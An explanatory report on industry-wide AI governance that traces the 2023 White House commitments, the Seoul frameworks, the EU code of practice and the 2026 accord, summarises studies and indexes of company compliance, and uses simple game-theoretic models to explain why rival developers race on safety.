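# Industry-wide governance of AI: what was expected by 2025, how developers set safety norms together, and how self-regulation compares with law

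## What industry-wide AI governance means

Governance is the way a group of people or organisations decides what its members may do, checks whether they comply, and responds when they don't. Governments do part of this through law, but companies, professional bodies, insurers and courts also do a good deal of it. AI governance applies this process to artificial intelligence, including who decides that a new system is safe enough to release and who could stop the release. It is industry-wide when the same rules apply to all the companies that build such systems, not just the company that wrote them.

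The systems at issue are mostly general-purpose AI models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from very large amounts of text and other data, and they can write, program, do research and operate other software. Only a few companies train the most capable ones. Since 2023 those companies have made public promises about safety, which many people expected to grow into a working industry-wide system by 2025. Judging whether they did requires clear definitions of words like "commitment", "standard" and "regulation", which politicians and companies use rather loosely.

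### The main terms

- A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are examples.
- A voluntary commitment is a public promise about safety that no law obliges a company to make or keep. One example, from the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is a promise of red-teaming, which means having people attack a company's own models in search of dangerous behaviour.
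- A standard is a written requirement specific enough for someone else to check whether a company has met it. "Run this test on every new model and publish the score" is a standard.
- A self-regulatory organisation is a body through which an industry writes rules for its own members and can discipline them, with or without government supervision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for US brokerage firms.
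- Co-regulation is an arrangement in which the law sets the duty and industry helps to write the detailed rules. The European Union's AI Act works this way for general-purpose models, with a code of practice that fills in the detail.
- Binding regulation means rules with legal force, which a public authority or court can enforce. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which carries fines, is an example.

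The term "frontier" is hard to define because the most advanced models keep changing. Where the 2023 White House text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful than any then on the market, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. On a strict reading, those clauses wouldn't apply to a company that released a model merely equal to GPT-4. California's lawmakers instead defined a frontier developer as a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they placed heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A computing threshold is easier to check, but it goes out of date as companies learn to build more capable models with the same amount of computing.

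The difference between a commitment and a standard matters because a company can keep a commitment such as "We test our models for biological risks" with a good test or a poor one. An industry rule that every developer must run a specific test before release, and must add safeguards above a given score, would be a standard. The *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit through which leading AI developers share safety information and publish good practice, describes a test that such a rule could require. The research group SecureBio built the test, which has 322 questions on practical virology, to find out whether a model can help someone who is stuck on laboratory work with viruses.

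Recent agreements consist mostly of commitments. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls. Each company promised "robust internal controls", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), but two competent engineers could disagree about whether a company has them. In December the signatories went further and promised to have "minimum internal standards" in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, though that wording still allows each company to adopt different standards.

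### From a company's own policy to a law with fines

The arrangements form a rough scale, from the least binding to the most.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | What a breach can cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company | The company | Bad publicity | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Joint voluntary commitment | Several companies, often with a government | Usually each company for itself | Bad publicity | The 2023 White House commitments |
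| Self-regulatory organisation | A body that the industry runs | The body's own examiners | Fines, suspension, expulsion | FINRA |
| Co-regulation | Lawmakers set the duty, industry helps with the detail | A public authority | Legal penalties for failing in the duty | The EU's AI Act with its code of practice |
| Binding regulation | Lawmakers and agencies | A regulator or court | Fines, orders, bans | California's frontier AI law |

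The Frontier Model Forum falls somewhere between the second row and the third. It has membership criteria, identifies good practice and publishes guidance, but it has no mandate to police its members.

An arrangement's place on the scale depends mainly on who can punish a breach, and much less on whether a president attended the signing. Trump signed the 2026 accord himself and called it "morally binding", but Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. That puts the accord in the second row. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) describes the accord as a path toward self-regulation, which seems a fair account of where it could lead.

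FINRA is the reverse, a private body that US law requires nearly every firm selling securities to the public to join. A federal agency supervises it, and a firm that FINRA expels loses most of its business. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have modeled their planned self-regulatory body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), on FINRA, but they plan to run it without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) found no account of what enforcement powers SAFA would have. Unless it gets some, it will be closer to the voluntary rows than FINRA is.

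The heads of the leading companies disagree about where on the scale the industry ought to end up. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared the proposals that three of them published in 2026:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that regulates flying. It could block the release of a model from its first day. This is binding regulation.
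- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants a FINRA for AI, which industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. It would begin with voluntary reviews before release, and these could later become a condition of selling a model at all, so this proposal starts in the middle of the scale and moves towards the binding end.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI wants a US-led international forum resembling the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify countries as well as companies, and would use access to frontier models and markets as leverage. This one doesn't fit the table well, since the penalty is exclusion and part of the membership is governments.

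Voluntary arrangements are often made with the expectation that law will replace them. The companies that signed up in 2023 intended their commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The 2026 accord includes only the weaker idea that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Congress has not passed the federal law anticipated in both texts, and Duball describes the legislation as at an impasse.

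### Safety norms and ethics norms

A norm is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, about how to behave. Safety norms for AI aim to prevent severe harm, such as a pandemic started with a model's help, an attack on a power grid, or a system its operators can no longer control. Ethics norms cover how AI treats people in ordinary use, mainly fairness, privacy and dignity.

A chatbot that gives a stranger expert help with a dangerous virus breaks a safety norm, even if it treats everyone fairly and politely. Discrimination can break an ethics norm without endangering lives, as when a hiring tool marks down applications from women. A chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts breaks both kinds of norm, because it can contribute to the teenager's death and fails to treat them with dignity.

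The industry's joint bodies have concentrated on safety. The Frontier Model Forum works mainly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and on advanced cyberattacks. In May 2025 it published a brief on biosafety thresholds, the levels of biological ability at which a model may need further assessment or stronger safeguards. Governments addressed a wider range of risks in 2023. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* refers to protecting Americans' "rights and safety", and that year's red-teaming promise covers "societal risks" as well as biological and cyber ones. The 2026 accord is narrower. The points Duball describes concern monitoring what models can do, keeping them from hacking into systems, and having auditors and board members review the results, but none deals with discrimination or privacy.

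One reason for the split is that competitors can agree on safety norms more easily than on fairness norms. Hardly anyone defends a model that explains how to make nerve gas, so the argument is about where to set the threshold and how to measure it. With fairness, people disagree about the goal. If a bank uses a model to approve loans, fairness could reasonably mean approving two groups of applicants at the same rate or making errors at the same rate for both. When the groups repay at different rates, a useful model generally cannot do both, and testing cannot settle which to prefer.

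Another reason is that laws on discrimination and data protection already support ethics norms. Duball notes that US state legislatures have concentrated on chatbots and on automated decisions about people. An industry agreement on fairness would have to fit around existing legislation, whereas an agreement on how to test a model for hacking ability, for example, would have far fewer rules to accommodate.

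### What a mature system would need

Older industries that handle dangerous technology suggest six requirements.

1. Common standards. Without the same written requirements, an outsider cannot compare one company with another. A pilot can land in Lagos or Lima because the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, publishes one set of rules for runway markings and radio calls.

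2. Wide membership. A rule that reaches only the careful companies misses the ones most likely to cause an accident. Practically every operator of a commercial nuclear power station belongs to the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which the industry set up after the Chernobyl disaster. The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, admits only firms that can show both the resources to build or deploy frontier models at scale and a track record on safety. That probably helps members to trust one another, but it means the Forum cannot do much about a developer with no such record.

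3. Shared information. One company's near miss should be a warning to the others. US airlines pool flight data with the FAA, so that a hazard one carrier notices can reach the rest before it causes a crash.

4. Outside checks. Companies have reasons to go easy on themselves, so someone else has to look. An airline cannot fly passengers in a new type of aircraft on the manufacturer's word, because an aviation authority must first certify the design. The nearest equivalent in AI is the third-party audit, an examination of a developer's safety practices by someone outside the company. The accord's signatories have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, though Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that nothing fixes when the auditors must finish their work.

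5. Consequences for breaches. These need not be fines, since losing customers, insurance or access to a market can hurt a company more. The FAA can ground an airline's planes, which costs the airline money from the first hour.

6. A way to revise the rules. After two jumbo jets collided on a runway in Tenerife in 1977 and killed 583 people, aviation authorities changed the standard radio phrases so that a controller would say "take-off" only when giving or cancelling permission for one. AI needs revision more often than aviation does. The models that marked the frontier in the 2023 commitments are now several generations old.

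The requirements depend on each other. An auditor with no standard to check against can only give an opinion, and a penalty has little effect if nobody can discover the breach.

Aviation also shows that such a system can achieve a lot, but slowly. In 1972, the worst year, 72 airliner crashes killed about 3,200 people. A typical year in the decade to the early 2020s had about 15 crashes and 400 deaths, even though far more people were flying. Better engines and navigation account for part of the improvement, but much of it came from investigating crashes one after another and changing the rules each time. The comparison with AI is weakest here, because even one accident of the kind that AI safety norms cover could be too many. AI governance would therefore have to learn from tests and near misses much more than aviation did in its early decades.

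### Chronology

The main steps towards such a system so far are these:

- September 2016: Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit in which companies discuss good practice with academics and campaign groups, on fairness as well as safety.
- July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House, and eight more companies joined them that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).
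- July 2023: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, which are policies saying which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them.
- July 2025: The European Commission published the code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act.
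- September 2025: California enacted the first US state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier models, and other states followed.
- September 2026: OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), and nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave the launch date of SAFA as the end of the year or early 2027.
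- September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, signed the White House accord.
- December 2026: The six signatories and the White House agreed the accord's first deadlines.

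## What was due by the end of 2025 and what was delivered

Expectations for industry-wide AI governance by 2025 came from several separate plans, most of which governments announced between July 2023 and May 2024. Nobody set a date for industry-wide governance as a whole. Some of the plans had firm deadlines, but others had none, which makes it hard to call them late.

### What officials and researchers expected

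In September 2023 the White House described the companies' voluntary commitments as "an important bridge to government action". The administration planned to issue an executive order first and also to seek bipartisan legislation. President Biden signed the order that October. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so the commitments have outlasted the order.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who led an international report on AI safety, welcomed the new voluntary commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", as Tech Monitor reported. By the end of 2025, the European Union and California had adopted such measures, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models had taken effect in August. The United States, home to most frontier developers, had not done so at the federal level.

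The third expectation was that countries would propose shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, which would mark the point where a model's abilities pose a severe risk. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* gives the example of helping someone to acquire chemical or biological weapons. At Seoul, 27 countries and the EU, but not China, set out to develop these thresholds. They aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, as a first step in a wider push for global standards, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, spoke of a "Phase Two" in which the world would take "concrete steps", according to TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*.

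The Paris summit ended without shared thresholds, and in December 2025 developers were still setting their own. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, collects their policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), which it updated that month. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It meets Google DeepMind's if it adds to the expected harm from people with low to medium resources, compared with a world without generative AI. A model could plausibly meet one threshold but not the other.

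### What the companies promised at the White House

The White House fact sheet of July 2023 has eight commitments:

1. Test models before release, partly with independent experts.
2. Share information about risks with other companies, governments and researchers.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies them has the model.
4. Make it easy for outsiders to find and report weaknesses.
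5. Develop ways to tell users that content is AI-generated, such as watermarks.
6. Publish each system's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses.
7. Do research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

Seven companies signed the White House voluntary commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. The September version extended the scope from models beyond the whole industry's frontier to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). This closed much of the gap in coverage for companies behind the leaders.

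The commitments had no deadline, and the White House created no way to monitor them. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything.

### What they promised in Seoul

The Seoul commitments were more specific, and their signatories were a much more international group than the White House's. Nine of the sixteen original signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China.

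Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. The full text, which is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy in a database of AI policy documents, required a framework to do roughly the following:

- set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, and explain how it chose them;
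- describe how the company would keep risks below those thresholds;
- set out what the company would do if a model reached one;
- explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing the risks.

The strongest promise was not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company could not keep the risks below its thresholds. But companies could change their approach as the science developed if they publicly explained why, and they could withhold details that were dangerous or commercially sensitive.

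There was already some reason for doubt. Four developers had agreed at the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not given it access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

### The deadlines and what became of them

| Item | Due | Result |
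|---|---|---|
| Proposals for shared risk thresholds, from 27 countries and the EU | Before the Paris summit, 10–11 February 2025 | No shared thresholds |
| Safety frameworks from the 16 original Seoul signatories | The Paris summit | Six companies complied fully, four partly, and six fell short |
| The EU's technical standards for the AI Act | April 2025 | Unfinished at the end of 2025 |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 May 2025 | Published on 10 July 2025 |
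| The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Took effect on time |

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency, the ITU, cites a civil society tracker for the result on the Seoul frameworks. Frameworks published later changed that result little. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had 20 signatories by February 2025, up from 16. By December 2025, METR counted 12 published frameworks, 10 from the original signatories and the others from Nvidia and Magic, a smaller developer.

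METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published no such policy: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

The EU's code was about ten weeks late. It was legally due on 2 May (*European Commission Publishes GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025), and the Commission received the final text on 10 July (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and other interested parties. Missing the deadline did less damage than in Seoul's case, because the duties the code explains were going to start on 2 August regardless, while Seoul signatories that published nothing faced no equivalent date.

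Companies could also publish a framework that lacked some of what the Seoul commitments called for. Those commitments included thresholds and a promise to stop developing or deploying a model if its risks stayed above them. In METR's December 2025 comparison, nine of the 12 frameworks had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six had all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

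The same 12 companies did worse on a stricter test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" about steps like pausing development.

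The practice was only two years old and was being compared with the nuclear industry, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. Their comparison within the AI industry is better evidence. A company that adopted the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks for each criterion would score 51%. The gap is widest in governance, meaning who decides and who checks, where a company combining the best practices would score 75% and the median company scores 20%. Only Anthropic documented anything like a senior risk officer, although appointing one requires no scientific breakthrough.

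### Did companies keep the White House commitments?

The White House text includes no test of whether a company has kept its commitments, so Wang and colleagues wrote one. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, two to seven per commitment, and took the wording from the commitments. A company scored a point for a question if its own published material showed that the answer was yes. To get the point for empowering its trust and safety team, for example, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

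Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, using material published up to the end of 2024. They agreed on 76%, which is reasonable, though two people tossing coins would agree about half the time. Vague wording in the commitments was a main cause of the disagreements, which the full team settled by discussion.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest (13%), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

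The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had at least 15 months to act, so signing two months earlier probably explains little of the gap. Inflection signed in the first group but scored only 37%. The other six early signatories, which were then the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, averaged 74%. The ten companies outside the Forum averaged 41%.

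We can't conclude that joining the Forum makes a company keep its promises, because its members were large developers with plenty of staff to test models and write up the results. The commitments also suited their business better than that of a company like Salesforce, and the Forum selects for companies that already have a record on safety.

The weakest areas were these:

- Security of model weights: 17% or 23%. The paper gives both figures, and the difference comes from Palantir, which appears with a score of 0 in one place and 100% in another. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.
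- Reporting by outsiders: 34%. Eight companies scored zero, which is odd for a commitment about advertising rewards to people who find flaws.
- Red-teaming: 35%. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they had tested for all the kinds of risk listed in the commitment.

Watermarking and related methods for tracing AI-generated content scored highest, at 92%, but that figure is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models got the points automatically. The eight that did make them still averaged 84%. Without the four watermarking questions, the average for all 16 companies falls from 53% to about 47%.

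A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Companies have good reasons not to disclose some things, such as how they guard their models' weights. Scores can also be too high. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. They also found companies claiming more than the evidence supported. Salesforce, for instance, cited its rewards for reporting security flaws without specifying that they covered its AI systems.

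The study is also limited by having no score from before the commitments, so it doesn't show how many of the promised actions they caused. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for example, but companies have a commercial reason to do that anyway. The 53% is best read as the share of promised actions that an outsider could confirm. The journalist Melissa Heikkilä had earlier found a broadly similar pattern when she questioned the first seven signatories directly in 2024. Six replied, and the evidence was stronger for technical measures such as red-teaming and watermarking than for sharing information or public reporting.

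### Where companies stood in 2026

The most recent broad comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers.

Staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, safety tests, press reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew about, using a fixed standard rather than comparing the companies with each other. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six areas to get each company's overall grade.

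| Company | Overall grade | Score (A = 4.0) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

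(OpenAI's overall grade is a C in the index's own table and a C+ in its text. A C+ is worth 2.3 on this scale, so OpenAI just missed it.)

No company scored above a C+ in the previous edition, in winter 2025, either. Meta's grade then rose, while those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell. Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), both near the bottom of the index, had promised a framework by the Seoul deadline of February 2025, but neither had published one by June 2026.

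Existential safety was the weakest area. It covers how a company prepares for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities: whether it has a credible plan for keeping control, monitors its models for signs of trouble, and does or supports relevant research. Six of the nine companies failed. The top three did better mainly because of their research, since the reviewers found that even these companies had "no explicit safety strategy". One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

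The Future of Life Institute concedes that these grades rely mostly on what companies choose to disclose and that it can't verify their claims. It also let the experts weight the indicators in each area as they saw fit. Each expert's grades are confidential, so readers can't tell whether the experts agreed on a D or split between a B and an F.

Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are also open to objection. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. A company could reject that call and still test its models carefully. These indicators can't have changed the overall grades much, since information sharing is one of six areas, but counting the endorsement mixes safety practice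 with agreement on policy.

The existential safety grades also depend on unsettled science. One reviewer argued against relying on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because "detection is not prevention". Plenty of researchers at the leading companies would dispute that, and a different panel might have given Anthropic or OpenAI a C. The six failing grades seem less open to dispute, because the reviewers mostly found little sign that those companies had engaged with the problem.

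The grades for safety frameworks are only partly independent support for Stelling and colleagues' low scores. The index took its indicators for that area from SaferAI, the non-profit behind the earlier study, and also drew on SaferAI's evidence, so only the grading was separate.

The survey was the companies' main chance to give their side. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai completed it. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and neither did xAI, for the first time since the index began. A few answers to particular criticisms are on record. Reviewers faulted Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. Alibaba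 and Z.ai deny US allegations that they have ties to the Chinese military.

The index's most important finding on the Seoul commitments is that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Anthropic did so in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026. The new version replaces the pledge with a commitment to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework now allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to competitors.

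The Seoul text let companies revise their frameworks if they gave reasons, and some revision is healthy in a field that changes this fast. But the promise not to build or release a model whose risks a company can't control had no exception for what rivals were doing. One reviewer saw such an exception in all the developers' frameworks: "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices".

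## Why competing developers need agreement on safety

A developer that spends three extra months testing a model pays for the tests itself and may lose customers to a rival that releases sooner. If the tests prevent a disaster, everyone benefits, including the rival. Each developer therefore has a reason to make its own caution depend on that of the others. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when developers can remain cautious in this situation and what kind of agreement would help them do so.

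### A race between two companies

Suppose companies A and B are about to release competing models. Each can be careful, testing thoroughly and acting on the results, or cut corners and release early. The numbers below show how well each company does overall, counting both its profits and its share of any harm. They are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for real developers.

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
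|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A cuts corners | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If company B is careful, company A gets 5 by cutting corners and 3 by being careful. If B cuts corners, A gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by being careful. So A does better by cutting corners whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 1, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. A promise made beforehand doesn't help in a single round, because each company still gains by breaking it.

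### What changes when the race continues

Developers release one model after another, so a company that cuts corners on safety now may face a less careful rival next time. For example, each of two companies might stay careful until the other cuts corners, and cut corners itself from then on.

Whether this threat works depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one point in the next round. δ is low if a company is impatient or thinks the race may soon be over. For example, a company that would value next round's point at 0.9 if the next round were certain, but sees a 40% chance that there will be no next round, has a δ of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

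- Being careful forever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + ..., which adds up to 3/(1 − δ).
- Cutting corners brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, which adds up to 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Being careful is at least as good if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which holds when δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Now suppose B needs four rounds to notice. A collects 5 points in each of those rounds before B retaliates, and the condition becomes 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ⁴. That requires δ⁴ ≥ 0.5, or δ of at least about 0.84. A company with a δ of 0.7 would therefore stay careful if its rival could detect cheating after one round, but would cheat if detection took four.

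Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion with a more realistic model. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when that risk is low, restrain themselves when it is high, and can sustain either pattern when it is in between. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

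Meeting the condition on δ makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two companies that expect each other to cheat can keep cutting corners forever, however patient they are. It can also be hard to tell what counts as cheating. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that an unclear agreement gives companies no bright line to respond to, and that some forgiveness can stop a misunderstanding from causing lasting distrust. They also warn that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single-round game.

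### When a penalty is large enough

An outside penalty can work even in a single round. A company that cares only about its average result complies when

chance of detection × penalty ≥ gain from cheating.

In the game above, A gains 2 points by cheating on a careful rival. To deter this, the penalty must be at least 20 points if the chance of detection is 10%, but only 4 points if it is 50%. With better monitoring, penalties can therefore be much smaller.

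A company can't lose more than it has, so no fine can make up for a tiny chance of detection if the prize for winning the race is big enough. Askell and colleagues raise the same problem for liability, because companies may give too little weight to catastrophes that would cost more than they can pay. Exclusion from an industry body can also serve as the penalty if membership is worth something.

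### When assurance is enough

Suppose cutting corners alone brings 2 points instead of 5, perhaps because the company would suffer from the accident too. If B is careful, A now prefers to be careful as well, since 3 is more than 2. If B cuts corners, A still prefers to cut corners, since 1 is more than 0. This is an assurance game, or Stag Hunt, and the companies can settle into both being careful or both cutting corners.

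Here A needs to be confident that B will be careful. If p is the chance that B will be careful, A expects a payoff of 3p from being careful and 2p + (1 − p) from cutting corners, so it should be careful whenever p is at least 0.5. B could give A enough confidence by publishing test results or letting in an inspector, even with no penalties for cutting corners. In the original game, A does better by cutting corners however confident it is in B, because 3p is always less than 5p + (1 − p).

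Researchers disagree about which game describes AI development. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races to build more capable systems as Prisoner's Dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a Stag Hunt. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that even a race between states to build superintelligence is an assurance game, because the race is so dangerous that each side would rather cooperate if the other did. But this depends on what the players believe. A company confident that it can control whatever it builds may still prefer winning the race to cooperating, even if its rivals would cooperate.

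The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) show how much the case for cooperating on safety depends on the estimated risk. Unsafe development earns more points in every round. Before counting the risk, two players who always choose it expect 68 points each over the whole game, against 59 for two who are always safe. But unsafe players can also lose everything, and mutual caution is better only if the chance of that is above about 13%. Two companies that put the risk at 5% and 25% would therefore disagree about whether they would both gain from agreeing to be safe.

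### What makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with one winner. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winning team's project succeeds with probability s, and otherwise there is a disaster.

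Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and lowering safety makes its own project more dangerous if it does, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

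The model has separate formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams raise the risk in all of these cases. More enmity does too, except with two teams who know nothing about capability, where the risk stays at 0%. More surprisingly, information also raises the risk. A leader that can see a rival close behind has a strong reason to drop precautions, whereas a team that knows nothing has less to react to.

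Later work narrowed this apparent case against openness between developers. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that public information is more dangerous than private information only when a small lead is likely to decide the race. When small leads matter less, public information reduces the risk overall, because rivals that discover they are far apart compete less.

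Also, the information in the model is about capability, and the race happens only once. In a repeated race, companies need to know whether their rivals are keeping an agreement. An industry body could report that a member had run the required safety tests without revealing how close that member was to its next breakthrough.

### What makes cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues identify five things that make a company more likely to cooperate. In terms of the two-company game they are:

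- more trust, meaning a higher estimate of the chance that the other company will be careful;
- a larger reward when both are careful (the 3);
- a smaller loss from being careful alone (the 0);
- a smaller gain from cutting corners alone (the 5);
- a worse result when both cut corners (the 1).

Customers who pay extra for safe products raise the scores for being careful, 3 and 0. Fines and liability lower the scores for being careless, 5 and 1. A 3-point penalty that was sure to be imposed would turn the 5 into 2 and the 1 into −2, and being careful would then score higher whatever the rival did.

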